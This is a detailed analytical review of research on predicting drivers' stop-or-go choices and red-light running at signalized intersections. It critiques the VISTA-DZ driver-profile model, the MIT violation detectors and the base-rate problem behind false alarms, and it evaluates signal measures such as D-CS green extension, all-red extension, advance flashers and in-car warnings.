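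The model's accuracy is less impressive if the three seconds come after the onset of yellow, because the model would then partly be recognising a choice the driver has already made. In one passage of the paper they come after the onset, and in the others before it. Wei and colleagues justify the recurrent network with the example of gradual early braking and strong late braking. They place this braking before the onset, but it would make more sense after it, since drivers have little reason to brake hard for a green light.

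### What the profile added

The main test used 193 simulator approaches, a random fifth of the data, so all 20 drivers also appeared in training. Wei and colleagues compared five networks. They later trained the same five again for their tests on road data, and the published percentages fit a simulator test set of the same size. Converting both sets of results into counts shows how stable they are:

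| Network | Correct out of 193, main test | Correct out of 193, later test |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no profile | 168 (87.05%) | 163 (84.46%) |
| Large, no profile | 169 (87.56%) | 163 (84.46%) |
| Small, profile rescales features | 176 (91.19%) | 166 (86.01%) |
| Small, rescaling and simple attention | 178 (92.23%) | 171 (88.60%) |
| Full VISTA-DZ | 180 (93.26%) | 174 (90.16%) |

In the main test, the full model predicted 12 more approaches correctly than the small network without a profile. A larger network without a profile predicted only one more correctly than the small one, so the improvement doesn't come from size alone. Chance would not usually produce a gain of 12 on one test set, but it could produce the gain of two from each of the last two steps.

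All the main results come from training with a single random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. A different seed could shift any result by a few approaches. The later test gives some idea of how much the results can vary, since every network made 5 to 10 fewer correct predictions. The full model's lead was almost unchanged at 11 approaches, which supports the claim that the whole design helps with familiar drivers. But the gain from rescaling alone, which Wei and colleagues call the largest single improvement, fell from 8 approaches to 3.

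A separate experiment with a simpler network compared ways of describing the driver. Accuracy was 84.1 percent with no description, 85.5 percent with plain statistics, and 87.2 percent with the written profile added as an ordinary input. Supplying both as ordinary inputs gave 85.0 percent, less than either alone. Using the written profile to rescale the features raised accuracy to 89.5 percent. The experiment didn't include rescaling the features with the statistics, so it's unclear how much of the final gain requires a language model.

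The profile helped less with timing. In the same experiment, the average error in the predicted decision time fell from 0.36 to 0.33 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels only 60 cm in 0.03 seconds.

### Drivers the model had not trained on

Each driver's profile is fixed, so a network tested on drivers from its training data could use the 384 numbers simply to identify the driver, as it could with the three averages. Wei and colleagues therefore trained the model 20 more times, each time leaving out all of one driver's approaches and testing on them. The average accuracy was 90.22 percent, about three points lower than in the main test. If the profile kept the accuracy high, this result suggests that the model learned something more general, because identifying drivers would not help it predict the decisions of a driver who was not in the training data.

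It is unclear how much the driver profile contributed to the 90.22 percent accuracy, because no network without a profile was tested on new drivers. Such a network got 87 percent right on familiar drivers and might have done nearly as well on new ones.

Accuracy also varied widely between drivers. The model correctly predicted all 47 of Driver 14's decisions, but only 31 of Driver 19's 47, or 66.0 percent. The next lowest accuracy was 76.6 percent, for Driver 5. Wei and colleagues attribute Driver 19's result to a nearly even split between stopping and going, but a driver with an even split could still be perfectly predictable, for example by always going from within 60 m and always stopping from farther away. Driver 19 must either have been inconsistent in similar situations or have followed a pattern that the profile didn't capture. For drivers like this, Wei and colleagues recommend that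 the model report its uncertainty or defer to a cautious policy.

A more serious problem is that the held-out driver's profile may have been built from the test data. Wei and colleagues supplied a profile in every test but do not say whether the history behind it excluded the test approaches. It probably did not, because the 20 test sets add up to 961 approaches, which is the entire simulator dataset. Every recorded approach by a held-out driver was therefore in the test, leaving none for a separate history. Unless the researchers had other recordings, each profile summarised the same decisions that the model was supposed to predict.

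A profile based on all of a driver's approaches would reveal how often the driver went, though not the outcome of any single approach. If a driver went in 42 of 47 approaches, the profile would show that "go" is right about nine times in ten. A real history would come from earlier drives and give only a rough estimate of how often the driver will go in future. A fair test would build the profile from, for example, a driver's first 20 approaches and predict the rest. Until someone does that, 90.22 percent is probably too high an estimate for a new driver, even one with a recorded history.

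### From the simulator to the road

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a model trained in the simulator works in a real car, using the 172 approaches by six drivers in Riverside. VISTA-DZ was right in 84.88 percent of cases when trained on all the simulator data and no road data. They then held out each road driver in turn and trained on the other five. The average accuracy was 86.25 percent with road data alone and 89.35 percent when they added the simulator data.

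Those two averages give a driver with nine approaches the same weight as one with 64. With every approach weighted equally, the model predicted 146 of the 172 correctly when it trained only on the 961 simulated approaches, 146 when it trained only on the much smaller number of real approaches by the other road drivers, and 154 when it trained on both. More than half of the gain over road data alone came from one driver.

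In another experiment, VISTA-DZ again trained only on simulator data, but its accuracy on the road was 70.93 percent, or 122 out of 172. Wei and colleagues explain that this version trained on part of the simulator data because they kept the rest for testing. That would mean about 770 approaches instead of 961, from the same 20 drivers. Having a fifth less data of the same kind seems unlikely to account for 24 fewer correct predictions. Some of the difference may come from the training process, which can produce networks that perform equally well in the simulator but differently on the road.

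Training on road data alone produced a similar gap, with 86.25 percent in one experiment and 79.23 percent in the other. Holding back simulator data can't explain this gap, but a different division of the road data might.

The second experiment included all five networks, so it shows whether the profile helped on the road:

| Network | Trained on simulator | Trained on road | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
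| Small, no profile | 78.49% | 79.49% | 79.66% |
| Large, no profile | 76.74% | 78.85% | 82.39% |
| Small, profile rescales features | 78.49% | 78.65% | 79.09% |
| Small, rescaling and simple attention | 76.74% | 78.39% | 81.13% |
| Full VISTA-DZ | 70.93% | 79.23% | 80.08% |

In every column, a network without a profile was the best or tied for best. The full model was the best of the five in the simulator, but when trained only on simulator data it was the worst on the road, predicting 13 fewer approaches correctly than the small network without a profile. Wei and colleagues suggest that a larger, more flexible model learns details of the simulator that don't hold in a real car.

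The driver profiles may have added to the problem. A vision-language model wrote the simulator drivers' profiles from plots, while the researchers created the road drivers' profiles by inserting statistics into a fixed text template. A model trained only on simulator data had therefore never received a profile written that way. This can't be the whole explanation, since the small network with rescaling used the same profiles and tied for first place.

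With only six road drivers, most differences in the table are too small to rank the networks, and they don't prove that profiles are useless. But the advantage that profiles gave in the simulator did not appear on the road, even though the researchers calculated the road profiles from the same drivers' available approaches and decisions, which should have favoured the networks that used them.

### Who could have a driver's profile

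A driver's own car is the most obvious place to build a profile. It can record speed and braking directly, but it needs a camera or a radio message from the signal to detect when the light turned yellow. Wei and colleagues also mention fleet vehicles and regular commuting routes, where the same person drives past the same lights many times.

Some of the information in the simulator profiles would still be missing. In the simulator, drivers pressed a button when they decided whether to stop or go. In a real car, the brake pedal shows roughly when a driver decided to stop, but a driver who decides to go may not move their foot at all. The road profiles therefore used the speed at the onset of yellow instead of the speed at the moment of decision.

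Building a profile also takes time. The indecision zone covers about three seconds of travel, so at a signal with a 100-second cycle, a car that arrives at random has a 3 percent chance of being in the zone when the light turns yellow. A driver who passes ten such signals a day would have a useful example about every three days, and 30 examples would take around 100 days of driving. A profile based on fewer examples can easily be misleading. A driver who goes 70 percent of the time has a one-in-six chance of stopping in at least three of the first five cases, and would then look like someone who prefers to stop.

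An autonomous vehicle has no such history for a passing stranger's car, and neither does a traffic signal. Qin and colleagues propose that autonomous vehicles and traffic operators use personalised models to predict what other vehicles will do, but they don't explain how either would get the other drivers' averages. A signal detects each car for only a few seconds. To build its own profiles, it would have to recognise returning cars, by their number plates for example, and store how each one behaved. That would amount to tracking people's movements, and each profile would still combine the behaviour of everyone who shares the car.

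The car could instead send its driver's profile to the signal or to nearby vehicles, but this would disclose a lot to strangers. A VISTA-DZ profile begins as a readable description of how aggressive and consistent a person is, and the four-driver study's table of driver statistics includes how often each person ran a red light. An insurer or employer might well want to see either.

A 2016 study reviewed by Wei and colleagues found that data from a car's internal sensors can identify the driver from a single turn. This would help a shared family car choose the right profile, but it also means that removing names from detailed driving records would not be enough to protect drivers' privacy.

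A car could reveal less about its driver by keeping the profile on board and sending the signal only a prediction, such as an 80 percent chance of stopping. The signal would have to rely on that prediction without being able to check the calculation. Only cars with the necessary equipment could send one, so for all other traffic the signal would still need a model that works without a profile.

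## Predicting which drivers will enter on red

Most drivers who go at a yellow light enter lawfully, so correctly predicting that a driver will go does little to identify who will run the red. In a combined 21 months of loop-detector data from the three Minneapolis intersections, the Caltrans researchers counted 85,543 stops, 86,214 entries on yellow and 1,390 entries on red. Red-light runners were only 1.6 percent of the drivers who went.

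Some of these drivers are in the indecision zone and misjudge the time. With the 4.33-second yellow from the earlier example, a driver who holds 20 m/s and crosses the line half a second after the light turns red was 97 m away when it turned yellow. A driver who crosses four seconds after red was 167 m away, a distance at which almost everyone stops, so a stop-or-go model would wrongly predict with high confidence that this driver would stop.

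*Severity analysis of red-light–running behavior at signalized intersections* makes a similar division, treating violations in the first 3 seconds of red as less severe than those between 3 and 10 seconds. Some late violators may never have noticed the signal. Hoehener, Green and Del Vecchio (2015), in *Stochastic Hybrid Models for Predicting the Behavior of Drivers Facing the Yellow-Light-Dilemma*, cite statistics in which distraction or inattention is the most common contributing factor in crashes at signals. Because such drivers don't react to the yellow, a predictor can identify them only by continuing to check whether they brake.

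### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a changing signal and 10 of them will run the red. A detector catches 85 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Driver will run the red | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Driver will not | 49.5 | 940.5 |

The detector raises 58 alarms, of which 15 percent are for drivers who enter on red. Catching every violator would raise that share to only 17 percent, because most alarms come from the much larger group of other drivers. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. The detector classifies 94.9 percent of drivers correctly, which is worse than the 99 percent it would get by never raising an alarm.

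Boone Avenue, one of the Minneapolis intersections, had about 350 recorded decisions and three red entries a day. The same detector would produce about 17 false alarms and two or three correct ones there each day. Jonathan How, who worked on the MIT study described below, told MIT News that drivers who get too many needless warnings will soon switch the system off.

### The MIT study

Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues at MIT tested two detectors on radar data from an intersection in Christiansburg, Virginia (*Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data*, 2011). The radar tracked cars from about 150 m away. The researchers counted a violation if a car crossed the stop line on red and went at least 3 m farther within half a second. That requires an average speed of at least 6 m/s, so it excludes drivers who creep over the line. They selected 1,673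 violators and 13,724 drivers who stopped.

The better-known detector uses a support vector machine, which classifies the car as "violator" or "compliant" ten times a second from its distance, speed and acceleration. A filter then combines the last 1.5 seconds of these classifications into an estimate of how likely the driver is to comply, giving recent ones more weight. In the version that Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2015) describe in *System and Method for Providing Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections*, the detector raises an alarm unless this estimate exceeds 0.9. With their settings, a single "violator" result triggers an alarm if it is the latest reading, but not if it is a second old.

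In the study's main result, the detector identified 85 percent of violators after the researchers tuned it to keep false alarms below 5 percent. These are the rates in the example above. But the test data contained one violator for every five or ten compliant drivers. Hoehener and colleagues calculate that even with that mix, at most 63 percent of the alarms were real. With one violator in 100 drivers, the share would be 15 percent.

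The test also left out drivers who entered on yellow, so the MIT detector's false-alarm rate applies only to drivers who stop. In Minneapolis, 62 drivers entered on yellow for every one who entered on red. A car that crosses just before the red moves almost exactly like one that crosses just after it. Knowing how much yellow remains would help to tell them apart, but the detector did not use the signal's timing. A signal that used the detector could therefore get many more false alarms from drivers who lawfully enter on yellow.

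In an early test on 400 approaches, the detector that caught more violators also raised more false alarms. The support vector machine detected 74.4 percent of violators, with a false-alarm rate of 5.1 percent. A hidden Markov model, which compares the car's motion with learned patterns for violators and compliant drivers, detected 94.6 percent at one setting, with a false-alarm rate of 11.2 percent. Among 1,000 drivers, 10 of them violators, the hidden Markov model would catch about two more violators and raise about 60 more false alarms.

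All these results come from one intersection. John Dolan of Carnegie Mellon University called them encouraging in the MIT News article, but said that such methods would have to be evaluated at a wide variety of intersections.

### Predicting early or predicting accurately

A car travelling at 20 m/s, two seconds from the stop line, can still stop in time if its driver brakes at 5 m/s², ignoring reaction time. At 1.6 seconds the driver must brake at 6.25 m/s², and at one second at 10 m/s², which is about the limit for tyres on a dry road. Waiting until the last second therefore makes prediction easier, because a car still at full speed can barely stop, but it leaves anyone who receives the detector's warning little time to respond.

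Aoude and colleagues compared warnings given 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0 seconds before the violator would reach the intersection. They estimated from earlier measurements of human response times that 45, 80 and 90 percent of drivers, respectively, could react within those times. The estimates were for drivers on other approaches who were stationary or moving very slowly, so a driver at speed would need longer.

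Multiplying the detection rate by the share of drivers who can react gives a rough measure of how many violations a warning could help with. The table does this for the MIT detector, with false alarms held at 5 percent, and for the model that Hoehener and colleagues built:

| Warning time | Drivers able to react | MIT: violators detected | MIT: detected and able to react | Hoehener and colleagues: violators detected | Hoehener and colleagues: detected and able to react |
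|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 45% | 85% | 38% | 96% | 43% |
| 1.6 s | 80% | 77% | 61% | 96% | 77% |
| 2.0 s | 90% | 66% | 59% | 81% | 73% |

The MIT detector's 85 percent figure applies only to the one-second warning, which is too late for more than half of drivers to react. With a two-second warning, more drivers could react, but the detector misses a third of the violators. Of the three warning times, 1.6 seconds is best for both methods, though only slightly better than two seconds. This agrees with the MIT researchers' view that the best time for a warning is one to two seconds ahead.

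Hoehener and colleagues used a stochastic hybrid model, which treats a driver as in one of a few modes, mainly braking or coasting. Each mode has its own equation for how the car moves, with some random variation. The model starts from how often drivers in the training data braked. Among drivers who were 4.2 seconds from the line when the light turned yellow, 93 percent braked, compared with 47 percent of those who were 2.8 seconds away.

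The model updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each new measurement. Suppose the light changes at 4.2 seconds, so the driver has a 7 percent chance of coasting, and the measured motion is 100 times more likely for a coasting driver than for a braking one. The probability of coasting rises to 88 percent. The model also simulates many possible continuations for each mode and counts how often the car ends up in the intersection on red. It combines the results into an upper estimate of the risk, and the researchers treated an estimate above 95 percent as an alarm.

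The model waits until two seconds after the light turns yellow, because by then about 90 percent of drivers have had time to respond. A car that was 4.2 seconds from the line when the light changed, and has kept its speed, is now 2.2 seconds away. A prediction made two seconds before the car reaches the line can therefore use only 0.2 seconds of motion, while one made 1.6 seconds before can use 0.6 seconds. The extra 0.4 seconds probably explains much of the rise in detection from 81 to 96 percent.

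The tests used driving-simulator data from people whose driving was not in the training set, which makes them harder than the MIT tests in that respect. But the figures in the table come from only 204 approaches, including 27 violations. The false-alarm rates were 4 percent at two seconds, 2 percent at 1.6 seconds and zero at one second. If one driver in 100 were a violator, about 17 percent of the two-second alarms and about 30 percent of the 1.6-second alarms would be correct. The zero rate at one second is also uncertain, because a true rate of up to 1.7 percent could produce no false alarms among 177 compliant drivers.

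Hoehener and colleagues also used a broader definition of a violation, counting any car in the intersection during red. Under a permissive law, this includes cars that entered lawfully on yellow and had not yet cleared the intersection. The definition is useful for deciding whether cross traffic is in danger, but it overstates how many drivers broke the law.

### Correcting for rare events

The Caltrans researchers tried to predict violations much earlier, when a car passed the loop 122 m before the stop line. At 20 m/s, the car is then about six seconds from the line, and sometimes the light has not yet turned yellow. The model uses a single detection of the car, along with the signal's timing and the behaviour of nearby cars. Each additional second of green remaining when a car crossed the loop reduced its odds of running the red by 82 to 96 percent, depending on the intersection. The odds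 were higher if a car in the next lane was going through or if the second car ahead had entered on yellow, which suggests that cars tend to follow one another through in groups.

Ordinary logistic regression predicts red-light running poorly because violations are rare. On a new month of data from one intersection, a logistic model predicted stop or go correctly in 87 percent of cases, but a similar model for red-light running detected only 43 to 49 percent of violations. The researchers then used rare-events logistic regression, keeping every violation in the training data and a random sample of about ten times as many other cases.

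This sampling makes violations look more common than they are. If one driver in 100 is a violator, keeping ten compliant drivers per violator instead of 99 multiplies the odds of a violation in the sample by 9.9. A model fitted to that sample might predict a 50 percent chance that a driver will run the red when the real chance is about 9 percent. If the sample had equal numbers of both groups, a prediction of 50 percent would mean a real chance of 1 percent. Copying the violations or giving them more weight in training distorts the probabilities in the same way.

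For logistic regression, the correction is simple. If *τ* is the real share of violators and *ε* their share in the sample, then:

corrected constant = fitted constant − ln[((1 − *τ*) / *τ*) × (*ε* / (1 − *ε*))]

In the example, this correction subtracts ln 9.9 (2.29) from every driver's log-odds. A further small adjustment accounts for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. Without these corrections, a model can still rank drivers correctly, but its probabilities will be badly calibrated.

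The researchers tested both models on a month of new data from each intersection, with 46,090 decisions and 321 violations in total:

| | Ordinary regression | Rare-events regression |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 627 | 1,055 |
| Real alarms | 153 | 241 |
| Violations detected | 48% | 75% |
| Share of alarms that were real | 24% | 23% |

The rare-events model detected many more violations but raised 68 percent more alarms. Lowering the ordinary model's cutoff would also have increased its detection rate, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new method. But the AUC also rose, from 0.67–0.71 to 0.78–0.86. Correcting the constant can't have caused this, because it shifts every driver's log-odds equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The improvement would have to come from the refitted coefficients, which is surprising for a model trained on only a fraction of the data.

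The corrected probabilities may also have been too high. If they had been accurate and the cutoff had been 50 percent, at least half the alarms would have been real. Only 23 percent were, so either the cutoff was much lower or the model overestimated the risk.

Even so, that share is better than the MIT detector's 15 percent in the example, although the prediction comes several seconds earlier. Knowing the signal's timing probably helps a lot. But the comparison isn't fair, because the Minneapolis model had a false-alarm rate of only about 1.8 percent, and the researchers inferred from loop data which drivers had run the red light.

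Published accuracy figures can hide these differences. *A Review on Drivers' Red Light Running Behaviour Predictions*, by Komol, Pinnow and colleagues, includes a table that lists an accuracy of 77.3 percent for a rare-events regression on loop data and up to 97.9 percent for other methods. In the Caltrans results, 77.3 percent is the share of violations detected at one intersection. The model's overall accuracy there was 98.1 percent, and never predicting a violation would have been 99.1 percent accurate.

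### Recent results from connected cars

More recent work has tested prediction at many intersections. Komol, Elhenawy and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Drivers' Red-Light Running Behaviour in Connected Vehicle Environments*, used data from 355 cars in Ipswich, Australia, that exchanged radio messages with 29 traffic signals. Each car recorded its speed, acceleration and rate of turning ten times a second. The whole dataset contained only 40 usable red-light violations, to which the researchers added 460 stops.

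Forty examples are too few to train a large neural network from scratch, so the researchers took recurrent networks already trained to predict whether cars would turn at an intersection and retrained only the final layer on stops and violations. They tested predictions made 10 to 40 m before the stop line, which gives 0.6 to 2.4 seconds of warning at 60 km/h.

The network's best overall accuracy was 73.6 percent, at 30 m. The test set had 115 stops and 10 violations, so always predicting "stop" would have been right 92 percent of the time. The network made about 33 errors, of which at most 10 could have been missed violations and the rest were false alarms. If it caught every violator, all of its errors were false alarms, affecting about 29 percent of the drivers who stopped. Even then, fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real if one driver in 100 were a violator.

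Another network detected 90 percent of violators at 20 m, but the test included only ten violators, so the true rate could easily be 60 percent. The effect of upsampling, which adds copies of rare cases to the training data, is also unclear, because Komol and colleagues report in one passage that it improved the detection of violators and in another that the network without it detected them better.

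Accuracy didn't fall steadily with distance, although the trade-off between early and accurate predictions suggests it would. It was 73.0 percent at 10 m, 70.3 percent at 20 m and 69.2 percent at 40 m. With so few violations, differences this small could be due to chance.

The in-car warnings may also have affected the data. About 90 percent of the participants received safety warnings, including red-light warnings, for six of their nine months. If the dataset includes those months, some drivers may have stopped only because of a warning, and the network would have learned to treat their approaches as ordinary stops.

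Scarce data is also a problem for systems that only have to recognise a violation as it happens. *Multi-Modal Computer Vision System for Red Light Running Detection* (2025) reports that a shortage of specialised datasets makes these systems harder to train, and that current automated systems often have high false-positive rates. The Ipswich study covered far more intersections than the MIT study, but its data included only 40 violations, compared with 1,673 in Virginia. It also used data from all 29 intersections in both training and testing, so it doesn't show how well a model would work at an intersection that wasn't in its training data.

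## Use by traffic signals and roadside warning systems

Traffic signals in several US states already act on predictions about approaching vehicles. The systems with published field results mostly use simple rules about speed and position instead of learned models. Four measures differ in what they predict and how early they need the prediction:

| Measure | Input | Prediction | Deadline | What changes |
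|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green extension | Each vehicle's speed and length, far upstream | When it will be in the indecision zone | Before the yellow | The green continues until the zone is empty |
| All-red extension | Speed of a car still approaching late in the yellow or during red | Whether it will enter on red | Before the cross street's green | Cross traffic waits longer |
| Advance flasher | The signal's own timing | When the green will end | Several seconds before the yellow | Beacons flash on a sign upstream |
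| Message to a connected vehicle | The signal's timing and the car's position and speed | Which colour the driver will meet | While the driver can still stop comfortably | The car displays or sounds a warning |

### Holding the green until the indecision zone is empty

Few drivers face a hard choice if nobody is in the indecision zone when the light turns yellow. Many signals on fast roads therefore have detectors at several fixed distances, and each car that passes one extends the green. But those distances suit only one design speed. If the zone runs from 6 to 2 seconds before the stop line, it covers 188 to 63 m for a car at 70 mph and 67 to 22 m for a car at 25 mph. A slow car 100 m away may therefore extend the green unnecessarily, since it hasn't reached its zone. In heavy traffic, there may never be a long enough gap between cars for the controller to end the green. The green then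 runs to its maximum length and ends even if cars are in the zone, which engineers call a max-out.

The Detection-Control System (D-CS), developed for the Texas transport department, tracks each vehicle separately. Two loops in every lane, 800 to 1,000 feet (about 245 to 305 m) before the stop line, measure speed and length, and the controller calculates when each vehicle will enter and leave the dilemma zone. Every half second, it counts the cars and trucks in the zone and predicts the counts for each half-second over about the next three seconds. During an initial period, typically 50 seconds, it ends the green only when the zone is empty in every lane. After that, it weighs the vehicles in the zone against the growing delay on the cross street and ends the green at the moment with the lowest total penalty. A truck in the zone carries an infinite penalty.

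Suppose a car passes loops 270 m from the line at 20 m/s. It will be in the zone from 7.5 to 11.5 seconds later. A truck that passes the loops one second after the car at 25 m/s will be in its zone from 5.8 to 9.8 seconds after the car passes. The controller can start the yellow before 5.8 seconds or after 11.5 seconds, when neither vehicle is in its zone.

D-CS needs only vehicles' arrival times, not a prediction of whether each driver will stop. These times are easy to calculate as long as vehicles keep their speed. Vehicles that slow down to turn make the calculation less accurate, and the guidance for D-CS recommends it only where fewer than 40 percent of vehicles turn.

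The Federal Highway Administration's *Field Evaluation of Detection-Control System* (2015) compared eight intersections in Florida, Illinois, Louisiana and Texas before and after the system (D-CS) was installed. It analysed 28 one-hour periods and adjusted for traffic volume and signal timing. With D-CS, red-light violations fell by 82 percent, the number of vehicles in the dilemma zone when the light turned yellow fell by 73 percent, and max-outs, in which the green reaches its maximum length, fell by 51 percent.

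The 82 percent leaves out some drivers who entered very late in the red. The researchers did not count these against D-CS because they thought no detection scheme would have prevented them. Four of the eight sites also had no upstream detection before, so almost any system should have helped there. Yet the raw weekday counts show smaller improvements at two of those sites than at the two in Illinois that already had protection:

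| Intersection | Earlier protection | Violations before | Violations after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings Lane, Illinois | Yes | 183 | 13 | −93% |
| Main Street, Illinois | Yes | 144 | 13 | −91% |
| LA 3162, Louisiana | No | 81 | 59 | −27% |
| Griffin Road, Florida | No | 290 | 194 | −33% |

These counts are not adjusted for traffic, and four sites are too few to explain the pattern. An earlier study in Texas found the opposite, with violations down 53 percent where D-CS replaced older advance loops and about 90 percent at the one site that had no such loops. Both studies suggest that D-CS can improve on older detection. However, it did not fully meet its design goal of having no truck in the zone when the light turned yellow. The number of trucks in the zone at that moment rose from one to three at Main Street and stayed at five at Cummings Lane.

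Crashes changed much less than violations. Rear-end and angle crashes together fell by 9 percent, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of almost 40 percent to a rise of 20 percent. The study found no effect on total crashes. The earlier Texas study reported 39 percent fewer severe crashes, a difference of only about nine crashes. Small samples may explain why crashes changed less than violations. Another possible explanation is that D-CS mainly stops drivers from entering the intersection in the first moments of red, when the all-red interval already protects cross traffic.

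Other agencies use newer sensors for the same purpose. *Dynamic dilemma zone protection system for high-speed signalized intersections* (Rahman, Kang and Biswas, 2023) describes a system at several Alabama locations that tracks vehicles continuously by radar. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS for Safe Intersections* (2025) reports that a Maryland system reduced the number of vehicles per hour in the zone by 18 percent in a field test. That is far below the 73 percent for D-CS, but the sites started from different conditions.

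The City of Bellevue's *Real-Time Traffic Signal Safety Interventions in Bellevue* (June 2026) describes a pilot in Washington state in which AI analyses sensor data and sends requests to the signal controller. The city has added protection for drivers facing a yellow light at two downtown intersections. The early results cover only measures for pedestrians.

### Holding cross traffic for a late car

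Green extension cannot help when a driver keeps going from far outside the zone or never notices the signal. The signal can still protect other people by holding cross traffic at red.

North Carolina has used dynamic all-red extension on rural roads since 2011. Simpson (2021) evaluated the system in *Dynamic All-Red Extension*. It measures speed with two loops about 10 feet apart. On a road designed for 55 mph, the loops are 240 feet (73 m) before the stop line, and any vehicle that passes them at 50 mph or more starts a 5-second timer. If the timer is still running when the all-red begins, the controller holds the all-red until the timer runs out.

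A car that passes these loops at 50 mph, three seconds into a 5-second yellow, will reach the line 1.3 seconds after the light turns red if it holds its speed. With the usual 1-second all-red, the cross street would have had a green for 0.3 seconds by then. The timer extends the all-red to 3 seconds, so the car is 38 m past the line when the cross street gets its green. This prediction uses speed at a single point and nothing about the driver. Some drivers who trigger the extension will still stop, since after a 1-second reaction they need to brake at 4.9 m/s², which is hard but possible.

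**Time lost to extensions.** At 40 cycles an hour, adding one second of all-red to every cycle adds 40 seconds of all-red an hour. A predictor that extends only 10 percent of cycles adds 4 seconds an hour with one-second extensions, or 12 with three-second extensions. But cross traffic gets no extra protection when the predictor misses a violator, while a fixed extra second protects it from every car that enters up to a second later.

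Extending 10 percent of cycles means 96 extensions a day. At Boone Avenue in Minneapolis, where about three vehicles a day entered on red, at least 93 of those would be unnecessary. That false-alarm rate would make an in-car warning useless, but an unnecessary extension delays waiting traffic by only a second. An agency can therefore accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer violators. At North Carolina's pilot sites, unnecessary extensions added an estimated 0 to 8 seconds of delay per hour on each treated approach. Busy urban intersections would have more unnecessary extensions and more people waiting.

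Simpson compared crashes at 16 intersections before and after installation, counting only those in which a driver on the main road ran a red light. In a simple comparison, these crashes fell by 42 percent. But the state had chosen many of the sites for their crash records, and a site chosen after a few bad years will often improve without any treatment. The sites averaged 1.2 such crashes a year, compared with 0.6 at similar untreated intersections.

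To correct for this, Simpson used the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own record with the number of crashes expected at similar sites. The estimated reduction shrank to 7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 40 percent fewer crashes to 27 percent more. Crashes fell by 32 percent at the ten intersections where the main road had several lanes, and by 35 percent at the seven of these that had received no other treatment. Both reductions were statistically significant.

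The study's official record also lists a 144 percent increase for one group, apparently the intersections of two-lane roads. One site in this group went from five crashes to ten. Its detector loops on one approach lay between the driveways of a gas station, so cars pulling out could miss the loops or cross them too slowly to start the timer. The other 15 sites had an estimated 25 percent fewer crashes. Poorly placed detectors can therefore cause a rule to fail even if it works on an open road.

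The study's benefit-cost ratio of 143 to 1 also depends on very few crashes. Installation cost about $5,000 per approach, and the estimated saving at the 11 sites with no other treatment was $1.98 million a year. North Carolina puts the cost of one fatal or disabling crash of this kind at about $3.29 million, so preventing one every 20 months would account for the entire saving.

Agencies can already buy signal controllers with this function. *Red Light Protection*, a presentation by Zinn, an engineer at the signal manufacturer SWARCO McCain, describes versions from several manufacturers. They differ in when they accept a request for more time. SWARCO McCain's controller accepts one during the yellow or the all-red, while Yunex's accepts one only during the all-red.

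In a San Bernardino trial, the detection line was 112 feet (34 m) before the stop line. A car that crosses the detection line at 35 mph, half a second before the signal turns red, will reach the stop line 1.7 seconds after it turns red, when a 1-second all-red has ended. A controller that ignores requests during yellow would miss this car unless the detector kept its request active into the red.

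More elaborate predictors have been tested less on live signals. *A conceptual framework for dynamic extension of the red clearance interval* describes a method that uses the real-time status of arriving vehicles to decide whether to extend the all-red and for how long. When field data were replayed in a model, classification was highly accurate and there were few false extensions, but the predictions were not used to control a real signal. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) proposes using measures of collision risk to extend the all-red, and leaves agencies to choose and validate the rule for converting risk into extra seconds.

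### Warning drivers before the yellow

An advance flasher is a roadside sign with beacons that start flashing a few seconds before the yellow. Suppose the sign is 200 m before the stop line and cars travel at 25 m/s, so they reach the line 8 seconds after passing the sign. If the beacons start 6 seconds before the yellow, a driver who has just passed the sign when they start will be 2 seconds from the line when the yellow comes, and can easily go through. Every driver farther back will have seen the warning.

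The controller must therefore set the end of the green six seconds in advance, but D-CS forecasts only about three seconds ahead. If a truck enters the zone after the beacons start flashing, extending the green for it would make the warning wrong. An agency that wants both beacons and green extension needs a longer forecast, which will be less accurate.

The evidence for flashers is weaker than for all-red extension. Researchers compared drivers' trajectories at 87 approaches in five US regions, with varying yellow and all-red times and with or without flashers or enforcement cameras. Drivers were more likely to stop where there were flashers or cameras. They also stopped more often at approaches with lower speed limits, longer crossing distances and pedestrian crosswalks. The model accounted for unmeasured differences between intersections, but agencies don't choose sites for flashers at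 random, so the comparison can't prove that the flashers caused the extra stops. More stopping also doesn't necessarily reduce crashes, since it can cause more rear-end collisions.

### Sending messages to connected vehicles

A connected signal broadcasts its current colour and the time until the next change. A car can combine this with its own position and speed to tell the driver what colour to expect, without predicting what the driver will do.

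Ali, Haque and colleagues (2021), in *Stop or go decisions at the onset of yellow light*, tested warning messages in the car with 78 drivers in a moving-base simulator. Each driver made one drive with messages and one without, in random order, on a simulated Brisbane street with a 40 km/h limit. In the drive with messages, a beep sounded and the words "Red light in 5 secs" appeared on the windscreen when the car was 5 seconds from the stop line. Without messages, 51 drivers (65 percent) went through the light, compared with 26 (33 percent) with them.

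But the two drives may not have been comparable. At the recorded onset of yellow, drivers were on average 30 m (3.0 seconds) from the line without the message and 51 m (5.3 seconds) with it. Stopping from 51 m takes only about half the deceleration, so many of the drivers who got the message might have stopped anyway. According to the paper, the yellow lasted 3 seconds and drivers had 2 seconds to read the message, so the 51 m may instead be the distance when the message appeared.

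Ali and colleagues included distance in their statistical model and estimated that a typical middle-aged man driving at 9 m/s would have a 70 percent probability of going without the message and a 49 percent probability with it. But the distances in the two drives hardly overlapped, so there was little data to separate the effect of the message from that of distance.

The effect also differed between drivers. The model estimated that the message made about 64 percent of drivers less likely to go and about 36 percent more likely to. Knowing how much time is left can help a driver decide to go as well as to stop. For women, the coefficients imply an average effect close to zero (−0.889 + 0.841 = −0.048 in log-odds). Both the split and the gender difference are imprecise because the study had only 28 women and one drive in each condition.

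Every driver who passes a flasher can see it, but a message shown inside one car also doesn't warn the driver behind. If the following car isn't connected, its driver may not expect the car ahead to brake early.

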